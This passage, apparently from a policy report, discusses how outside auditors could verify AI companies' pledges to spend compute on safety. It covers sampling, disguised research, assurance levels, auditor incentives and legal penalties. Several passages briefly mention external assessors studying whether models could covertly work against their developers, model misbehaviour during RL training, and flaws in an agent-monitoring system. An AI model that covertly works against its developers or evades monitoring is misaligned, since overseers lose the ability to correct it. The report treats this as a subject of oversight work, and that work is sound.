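| 30 | 13 points | 7.2–9.8% | 74% |
| 200 | 5 points | 8.0–9.0% | 13% |
| 800 | 2.5 points | 8.3–8.7% | 0.03% |

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. Judging by the table, 30 would be enough to expose widespread mislabelling, but not to show whether a firm narrowly missed its target.

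The margin covers only sampling error and assumes that the auditor classifies every job correctly. Suppose that, besides the 30 clear errors, another 40 of the 200 jobs served both safety and capability. Safety's share is 8.5 per cent if those jobs count in full, 7.5 per cent if they count half, and 6.5 per cent if they don't count at all. The way the auditor counts mixed work can therefore change the result by two percentage points, while sampling error changes it by one. To reduce disagreements, two reviewers could classify each job separately, and the auditor could publish how often they differed.

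An auditor also can't tell from sampling whether the work was any good. A badly designed experiment can use as many GPU-hours as an important one, and a firm short of its target late in the year could make up the difference by repeatedly rerunning an old safety experiment. An auditor may notice the repetition, but judging the quality of research takes experts in the field, who often disagree.

### Searching the rest of the firm's compute

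Some of the remaining 90 million hours of research may be safety work that nobody labelled. Suppose the auditor samples another 200 of these GPU-hours and finds that two belong to safety jobs. Applying that 1 per cent share to all 90 million hours would add 0.9 million hours and raise the firm's total from 8.5 to 9.4 million.

This estimate is much less certain than the earlier one because each draw represents nine times as much compute. The 95 per cent range runs from about 0.1 to 3.2 million hours, so the firm could have kept its pledge or clearly missed it. A simple solution is to give no credit for unlabelled work. Firms would then have a reason to label safety jobs when they start them, and the auditor could test all of them in the same way.

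The more serious error is for the firm to record research as something else, which an auditor cannot detect by sampling the jobs labelled safety. If 20 million of the hours recorded as serving customers were really research, total research would be 120 million hours and safety's share would fall from 8.5 to 7.1 per cent.

AI Futures Project describes how an outside company could pay to use a firm's model, generate training data with it and send the data back to the firm. The firm's logs would show a paying customer, although the compute had helped to train the firm's next model. To prevent this, it proposes that firms promise not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customers' data.

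An auditor could test a spending or compute pledge by looking for payments to the firm's own customers. The search needs to be targeted, because random checks can easily miss a few deliberately disguised computing jobs. The largest customer accounts, jobs started by research staff and unusually long idle periods are good places to start.

### Testing additionality

An auditor can't prove that a pledge led to extra safety investment (additionality), but can collect evidence about it. Suppose safety's share of compute was 7 per cent in the base year, and a budget that the board approved before anyone proposed the pledge planned 8 per cent for this year. If the actual share was 8.5 per cent, the pledge may have added half a percentage point, or 500,000 of the firm's 100 million GPU-hours.

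A budget from before the pledge is a useful baseline only if the firm did not write it with the pledge in mind. The auditor should also ask whether a new law or a large customer required some of the extra work. Comparing the firm with rivals that made no pledge is of limited help because only a handful of companies build frontier models. The auditor can report the base-year share, the earlier budget and the new legal duties, but should leave readers to decide how much of the spending was additional.

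### Three levels of assurance

Accountants distinguish between three kinds of work that the public may loosely call an audit. The three kinds differ in how much the accountant checks and what the accountant claims in the final report.

- In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state an opinion with high but not absolute confidence. Audits of companies' annual accounts work this way.
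- In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less, often relying on interviews and on checks that the figures look plausible. The report concludes only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the claim is wrong.
- In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant settle on specific checks. The accountant carries them out and reports the findings without giving an opinion.

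Different steps in testing a compute pledge call for different kinds of work.

| Step | Suitable engagement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and base year | Agreed-upon procedures | The accountant can redo the sums, but the firm chose the definition |
| Inventory | Reasonable assurance for declared chips, limited assurance that none are missing | It is easier to confirm a chip than to prove that there are no others |
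| Invoices and logs | Agreed-upon procedures | The task is to compare records and list the differences |
| Jobs labelled safety | Reasonable assurance | The auditor can draw a large random sample, provided the definition is precise |
| Rest of the compute | Limited assurance | Disguised research is hard to rule out |
| Additionality | Agreed-upon procedures | The accountant can report budgets but not what would have happened |

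For the invented firm, the auditor could state with reasonable assurance that about 8.5 per cent of declared research compute went to safety and that the firm therefore missed its target. The statement covers only declared compute because the auditor has only limited assurance that the firm declared everything. The published opinion should also give the definition, the margin of error and any gaps the auditor could not explain. Dean and Larsen ask for much the same in their proposed disclosures, including an estimated error rate.

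When a firm's safety spending has been "independently reviewed," readers should check what level of assurance the auditor gave. An auditor giving limited assurance could truthfully report that no undeclared clusters had come to their attention, even if they never looked for any.

More thorough checks also take longer, so a broken pledge is detected later. A firm could therefore publish frequent figures that an accountant has checked lightly, and have an auditor examine the whole year's figures with reasonable assurance. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing compute figures every two weeks.

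### Verified compute disclosures

Most proposals for checking how companies use compute come from people who want to slow down AI development. They concern inputs, as a compute pledge does, but they are meant mainly to detect forbidden training rather than to confirm that a company is doing safety research.

The AI Futures Project has developed the closest thing to an audit of a spending pledge. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies should regularly report how they use their compute and have outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would confirm both that the company used the compute they can see as it claimed and that it has no other compute.

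Dean and Larsen turn this into a procedure. The company logs the GPU-hours and chip type of every job. For research jobs, it also records the job's owner, code and datasets. It keeps the text of conversations with its models unless a customer's contract forbids this. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that do not. A job that improves capabilities at all goes in the first group, even if it also helps safety. Under this strict rule, the invented firm's share would be 6.5 per cent.

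The public would see the shares, the method and the descriptions of sampled projects, but not the logs. A company would be harder to catch if it ran research through a customer account whose conversations it deletes, because an auditor couldn't read them.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, an auditor could still tell whether capabilities research took 64 per cent or 20 per cent. But the error would be larger than the 4 per cent that their example company uses for other research. A method can therefore be precise enough to enforce a cap on capabilities research but too imprecise to check a small safety pledge. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*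 (2026), Larsen and Dean also warn that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

### Inspectors, sensors and cryptographic proofs

Other proposals rely less on the company's own classification of its work.

| Method | What it measures | What stays confidential | Readiness | How a firm could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors inside the firm | Work logs, code, messages and chip activity | Very little from the inspectors | Can use the firm's existing monitoring systems | Keep work off those systems |
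| Audits of cloud providers | Compute supplied to each customer | The content of jobs | Can use existing billing records | Split work between providers |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | Data entering and leaving a known cluster | The data, if the auditor gets only the fingerprints | Research | Use a cluster the auditor doesn't know about |
| Current sensors | Electricity supplied to a chip | Code and data | Laboratory tests | Make one job look like another |
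| Cryptographic proofs | Which model produced a reply | The model's internal parameters | Prototype | Do the work in jobs that need no proof |

Inspection would reveal more than any other method. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a plan in which American and Chinese inspectors would have read-only access to companies' internal messages, work logs and code. These records could show why a team ran a job, which no sensor can measure, but the access would expose the companies' trade secrets to a rival country. A firm making a voluntary pledge could instead choose an auditor it trusts to protect its secrets.

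An auditor who can't read the code has to infer what a chip is doing from external measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current flowing to an Nvidia H200 chip while it trained a model, ran a finished model and did work unrelated to AI. Some of the recordings contain training hidden inside jobs declared as serving users. Auditors who identify jobs by comparing them with reference recordings must also make sure that nobody has tampered with those references.

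*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can already distinguish AI training from other work when the customer cooperates, but that nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise what they are running. Even a perfect classifier would be of limited use for checking a safety pledge, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests would probably look much the same from outside as training it to write better code.

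*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes how a company could try to prove to an auditor that a particular cluster ran no undeclared jobs. This method is similarly limited to providing evidence about what the cluster did, and others must decide whether the declared jobs comply with the rules.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that produces cryptographic proofs that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Checking a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) takes about 17 seconds. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much computation as running the model normally. If an auditor demanded proofs for one reply in a thousand, chosen at random, the total computation would rise by only about 7 per cent. This could help to confirm which model a firm's customers or misuse checks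 were using, but it would not cover training.

Experts and advocates give different impressions of how much auditors can do today. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what can be verified now or in the near future. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, wrote in December that the technical tools for verifying a treaty were not ready. He says he is not an expert, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also addresses this problem. It would require countries to switch off chips wherever inspectors could not verify their use well enough.

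How hard it is to check compliance depends largely on whom the auditor has to catch. Checks on a treaty have to work even against a government that might build secret data centres. AI Futures Project thinks auditors working inside companies, with government enforcement, should be enough for rules within one country. A firm that volunteers for an audit is easier still to check, as long as it gives the auditor real access. The auditor can then read code, compare invoices and sample jobs without any new technology.

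### Undeclared clusters and mixed-purpose jobs

The two hardest forms of cheating to rule out are using compute that the auditor doesn't know about and giving a misleading account of why a job ran.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A firm could rent some of the remaining compute through a partner or subsidiary. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that cloud providers share information, because a customer could otherwise split its work among several of them. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but not who is renting the chips inside. The firm's bank records are probably more useful, since they may show payments for the chips.

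*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking compute under a treaty, treats unknown data centres as outside its scope and as more of a political problem than a technical one. A voluntary pledge can be worded to avoid much of this problem. A firm that promises a share of its research compute can make the share look larger by hiding other research, but hiding it doesn't help if the firm promises a fixed amount, such as 10 million GPU-hours. The auditor then only has to confirm that the firm used those hours and that they went to safety. But a fixed amount matters less as the firm grows, as with OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge.

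Pledging a fixed amount doesn't help an auditor classify jobs that serve both safety and capabilities. A team could describe an experiment as a test of whether a model follows safety rules, then use the results mainly to make the model a better assistant. The code and logs might be identical either way. AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could estimate how much a company would gain by using any capability improvements from its safety research in its frontier models. The required amount of safety compute would then depend partly on that gain. Auditors would not have to label each job as purely safety or purely capabilities, but they would have to forecast the gain instead of counting GPU-hours, and the company is better placed to make that forecast.

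An auditor can also check who uses the results after a job ends. If the product team adopted them within a month and the safety team never mentioned them again, the job was probably mislabeled as safety work. Employees who worked on the project will often know this already, so confidential interviews may reveal more than another sensor would.

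## Who the auditors are, who pays them and what they see

To test a spending pledge, an auditor needs a firm's job logs, its invoices and the chance to question its staff. The outsiders who check AI companies today mostly get access to models instead.

### Six kinds of checker

| Checker | Who chooses and pays | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | The firm | Potentially everything | Members' careers depend on the firm |
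| Board committee | The firm's board | Auditors' reports and anything else it requests | Relies on others to find problems |
| External auditor | Usually the firm | Whatever the contract allows | May want to keep the client |
| Embedded evaluator | The firm chooses, funding varies | Internal tools, documents and staff, for weeks or months | Needs the firm's goodwill to stay |
| Government institute | The government, with the firm's consent | Unreleased models and some internal documents | Tests models, not budgets |
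| Whistleblower | Nobody | Their own work and their colleagues' | May lose their job |

An internal audit team can search job logs and ledgers without negotiating for access. But if it finds that managers relabelled product work as safety work, it may have to report the finding to those same managers. The Accord's board committee could help, because it receives both the internal and the external auditors' reports and could notice if they disagreed about safety spending. The committee is unlikely to discover a problem that neither auditor reported.

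METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several companies from outside. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated in the report that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers of a spending audit would need a similar statement.

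The two best-known government institutes are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI has voluntary agreements with both. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave CAISI early access to its ChatGPT Agent product. The British institute had more access, which TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* lists as unreleased versions of models with some protections removed, internal policy material and weekly meetings.

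Taxpayers fund these institutes, so they don't depend on fees from the companies they examine. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, and officials may share little of what they see with the public. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House would show its framework for vetting new models only to selected companies. If a government institute checked safety spending on similar terms, firms that weren't selected would not see the results and so could not respond to them.

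Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge, including the team's failed requests for chips, came from employees, who take a risk when they talk. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, their colleagues may now hesitate to speak to an auditor.

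### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September Amodei offered outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, with offices, access badges and company laptops. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman called this a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow. Both promises cover access and procedure but don't mention checking a budget.

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

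The announcement also includes a spending figure, which is rare. Anthropic and Accenture each "expect to invest at least $1 billion" over five years in building capacity for this work. For Anthropic that averages at least $200 million a year, about 1 per cent of the rate at which it was spending on compute in the first half of 2026. The companies state this as an expectation, which falls short of a pledge, and the announcement does not make clear whether Anthropic's fees to Accenture count towards its $1 billion.

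In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of outside evaluator:

- At the lowest level, organisations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
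- Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval.
- At the highest level, evaluators have access close to an employee's. METR is the only one so far.

Anthropic can't block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Accenture did not yet have the highest level of access, although Anthropic had announced a month earlier that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's.

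Six people may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents. A small team is less of a problem for checking a compute pledge, because the margin of error in a random sample depends on how many jobs the auditor examines and hardly at all on how many the firm ran. Even at a very large company, a small team could test a sample of the jobs labelled as safety work.

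OpenAI had already tried a limited version between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The two could read internal code and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and kept their devices on its premises. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

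On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model and records from that run |
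| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

The assessors can see much less than an OpenAI employee can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

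Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and sets different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement confirms that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo's assessors can speak to.

Thezvi welcomed the four agreements but pointed out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI has therefore not yet done what Altman promised. He set no deadline, so the company can still call the agreements a first step.

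### Why an auditor may please its client

Suppose an auditor makes $2 million a year in profit from an AI company and hopes to keep the contract for five years, or $10 million in total. If reporting a broken pledge raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, an honest report costs the auditor $3 million on average. If a false report has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $20 million in other business, the false report costs $1 million on average. An honest report would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were above 15 per cent.

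If the company could not choose its auditor, the auditor would lose nothing by reporting honestly, so even a small chance of being caught would deter it from lying.

The result of a compute audit depends partly on how the auditor counts mixed work. An auditor who wanted to keep a client could therefore choose the method that gave the highest safety share and defend that choice without lying.

Anthropic currently pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation work, but would like governments or a pooled fund to pay in the long run, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture has more at stake than its evaluation fee. In an open letter described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that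 embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and relies on other funding, including about $71 million in commitments that it raised in six months of 2026. It still depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models, which it could lose by offending them. Even so, in a published May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access five months later.

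### The Gujarat experiment

The most relevant evidence on how to reduce this conflict of interest comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Unlike most AI commitments, the audits were required by law, and they measured an outcome.

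Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit from a firm that they hired and paid themselves. An audit firm could keep the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

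The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system with four parts, and the other 240 kept the old one.

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover an honest audit and a modest profit.
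3. **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

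The researchers also back-checked some of the plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. At these plants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors also reported pollution readings 50 to 70 per cent higher than auditors under the old system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules, so it was not because the new system attracted more honest firms.

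About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread.) The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that pay for accuracy helped. The reform also didn't increase participation. In both years about 30 per cent of the plants under the new system submitted no audit, much as before.

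The result on honesty is more relevant to AI companies than the result on pollution. Plants cleaned up because a regulator that received a bad report could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity. Nobody automatically penalizes a firm that breaks a voluntary spending pledge, so honest auditors might report broken pledges accurately without getting firms to keep them. Auditors may also disagree about whether an experiment was safety work, while pollution readings taken with the same equipment should be similar.

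### Copying the reforms with few auditors and clients

In the first year of the experiment, Gujarat had 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants. The Accord has six signatories, and only a handful of organisations have evaluated frontier models with inside access.

| Reform | Could AI firms copy it? |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Yes, if they give up their veto over auditors |
| Central payment | Yes, easily |
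| Back-checks | Yes, within each audit |
| Pay for accuracy | Only in part |

Random assignment works even with few auditors because its main benefit is that the company can't choose its auditor, so a reputation for leniency brings an auditor no extra business. But conflicts of interest could leave very few eligible auditors. If there were five qualified auditors and three had other business with a company, that company would know it was getting one of the other two. Specialist evaluators such as Apollo and Goodfire are also hard to substitute for one another. Spending audits are easier to assign at random, since an accounting firm with a few machine-learning researchers could examine any of the six companies. An assignment of two or three years would give the auditor time to learn a company's systems.

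Paying auditors from a central pool doesn't require a minimum number of firms. If a thorough annual audit cost $5 million per firm, the six signatories would need a pool of $30 million a year, which they could divide according to how much compute each uses. Someone other than the companies would have to run the pool, because the companies could still jointly press for lenient auditors.

Back-checks need some adjustment because there are only six companies. If a second team repeated each company's whole audit with a probability of 20 per cent, there would be a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶) that no company would be back-checked in a given year. The team could instead re-examine a fifth of the sampled jobs in every audit, or 40 out of 200. If the first auditor had misclassified one job in ten, those 40 would include at least one mistake more than 98 per cent of the time. These back-checks would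 be more exact than Gujarat's in one respect, because a stored job log stays the same while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

Rewarding the most accurate half of the auditors makes little sense when there are only four or five of them. Auditors could instead earn a bonus for each judgement that the second team confirms, but on jobs that serve both safety and capability, this would reward them for guessing their colleagues' opinions. The bonus should therefore cover only facts both teams can verify, such as how many GPU-hours a job used.

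### Proposed standards for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), from the research group AVERI and dozens of co-authors, is the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers. It calls for outside experts to use non-public information to verify companies' safety and security claims. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company.

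| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly covers a particular system | Best current practice, proposed as the minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Covers risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
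| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The proposal lists compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews among the things an auditor may need to see. The seven-step audit of a compute pledge would probably be at about AAL-2, but ruling out secret clusters and disguised research would require AAL-4.

Brundage and colleagues also propose protections against the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues measured. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that supervises company auditors in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company,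 but do not settle who should pay. Some co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted the plan.

A narrower audit would check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Those commitments concern procedures, but the distinction also applies to spending. A compliance review could establish whether a firm spent the 10 per cent it promised, which is mainly what rivals need to know when deciding whether to match a pledge. An adequacy review would assess whether 10 per cent was enough.

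The Accord lacks this detail. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of the assessment firm Schellman objects that it requires an independent assessment without defining who is qualified to conduct it, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and one might even hire the firm that helped design its controls.

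Desai has a commercial interest in this argument, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that required accreditation. But National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* also found that the Accord names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test. The signatories did agree to develop standards, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Zuckerberg described the commitments as "a start".

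OpenAI has already shown how flexible the clause is. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its four November agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. The assessors, however, differ in what they assess, what access they have and what they may publish. Desai suggests that reports should state what the assessor left out, which would be useful whoever conducts the audit.

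### How much access a spending audit needs

AI companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. They worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, CNA reports, and rivals would often like to hire the people qualified to do this work. Each outside organisation that holds confidential material is also another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

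A spending audit needs less access to a company's most sensitive material than a safety evaluation does. The auditor needs to read the code of sampled jobs but not the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief would most want. The auditor can read the code on the company's premises and devices, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Rivals could learn a lot about a company's plans from a full list of its research projects, so the auditor could publish only the share spent on safety, the definition of safety used and the margin of error.

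The audit would also take a modest amount of staff time. If the auditor sampled 200 jobs and discussed each with a researcher for half an hour, the interviews would take 100 hours. Keeping good records of what each job was for would take more work, but the company would need those records anyway to know whether it was keeping its pledge.

Other restrictions would ruin the audit. Auditors have to be free to choose the sample and to look beyond the jobs labelled as safety. If the company approves every interviewee, it can keep the best witnesses away. Security concerns justify rules on where auditors read documents and what they publish, but they give the company little reason to choose the auditors' evidence.

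A more defensible restriction in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI prevents Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and would do limited harm to a spending audit, because an auditor who heard that a job was mislabelled could check the code and find out who used the results.

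Of the publicly known arrangements, METR's at Anthropic comes closest to giving an outsider the access that a spending audit needs. METR can use internal tools, talk to staff and publish without permission, and none of the reported grounds for redaction covers the share of compute that goes to safety. But METR's task is to assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has not announced that anyone will examine how much it spends on safety.

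## Penalties from regulators, courts and investors

An auditor who finds that a firm broke its spending pledge can only report it. The firm faces no consequences unless someone acts on the finding.

### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a penalty deters a rational offender only if the chance of detection (*p*) times the penalty (*F*) exceeds the gain from the offence (*G*), or *p* × *F* > *G*.

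Suppose a firm with a turnover of $40 billion spends $10 billion a year on compute. It pledges 10 per cent of that compute to safety but delivers 2 per cent, which saves it $800 million a year.

| Penalty | Amount | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Small fixed fine | $1 million | Not even certain detection is enough |
| 3 per cent of turnover | $1.2 billion | At least 67% |
| 10 per cent of turnover | $4 billion | At least 20% |

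The fine of $1 million is about an eighth of 1 per cent of what the firm saved, so better auditing would make no difference. With a fine of 3 per cent of turnover, better auditing could change the firm's decision, because the firm would cheat if it expected a 50 per cent chance of detection but keep its promise if it expected an 80 per cent chance.

Real penalties may need to be larger than the table suggests. If the firm underspends for three years before anyone acts, it saves $2.4 billion, and a single fine of $1.2 billion no longer deters it. The compute it diverts may also help it release a better product before its rivals, which could be worth more than the cost of the compute.

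Mistaken findings also weaken deterrence. If an audit wrongly finds an honest firm in breach with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* > *G*, because an honest firm may also be penalised. With a *p* of 90 per cent and a *q* of 5 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $941 million instead of $889 million. At that level, an honest firm would expect to lose about $47 million a year to mistaken findings, which it could avoid by making no pledge.

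### State laws and the EU AI Act

Several new laws penalize AI developers over safety. They mostly concern documents, reports and procedures.

| Law | What it punishes | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Missing safety documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the firm's own safety framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
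| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Missing reports and false statements | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaches of the duties on general-purpose AI models, misleading answers to the European Commission and refusal to give it access to a model | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

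SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a firm's framework committed 10 per cent of its compute to safety, California could treat a shortfall as a violation even if the firm never lied about it. But the law does not require the framework to include a spending figure. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company that does this can put a spending pledge in the voluntary document, where the duty to comply is less likely to apply.

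The closest thing to a test of that duty so far is a dispute over a procedure. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his office was looking closely at OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

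The state fines are far too small to deter the hypothetical firm. If it misreported its safety spending in four quarterly reports and California counted each as a violation of SB 53, it would owe at most $4 million. Under the RAISE Act, New York could fine it $10 million for the same four reports, $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. The RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 in most respects, but it is untested because it has not yet taken effect.

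Illinois's SB 315 could do more to improve detection, because it will require safety audits from 2028. Whether an auditor would notice a broken spending pledge depends on what the audit has to cover. An audit against a firm's published framework would cover a pledge in that framework, but might miss one made in a blog post. Even certain detection would achieve little if the fine were only a few million dollars.

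The EU's fines are large enough to matter. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and the maximum for the invented firm is $1.2 billion. However, the maximum depends on turnover in the previous financial year, which is a weakness because AI firms grow so fast. If the firm's turnover had tripled to $40 billion in a year, the maximum would be 3 per cent of $13.3 billion, or $400 million, which is half of what the firm saved by breaking its pledge.

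The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft, but it does not require them to keep spending pledges. The EU's code of practice comes closer, because companies that sign its safety chapter promise that their management will oversee the allocation of staff, money and computing power to the people responsible for managing serious risks, and that these resources will be appropriate to the risks. The code is one of the few regulatory documents that mention safety investment, although it gives no amount.

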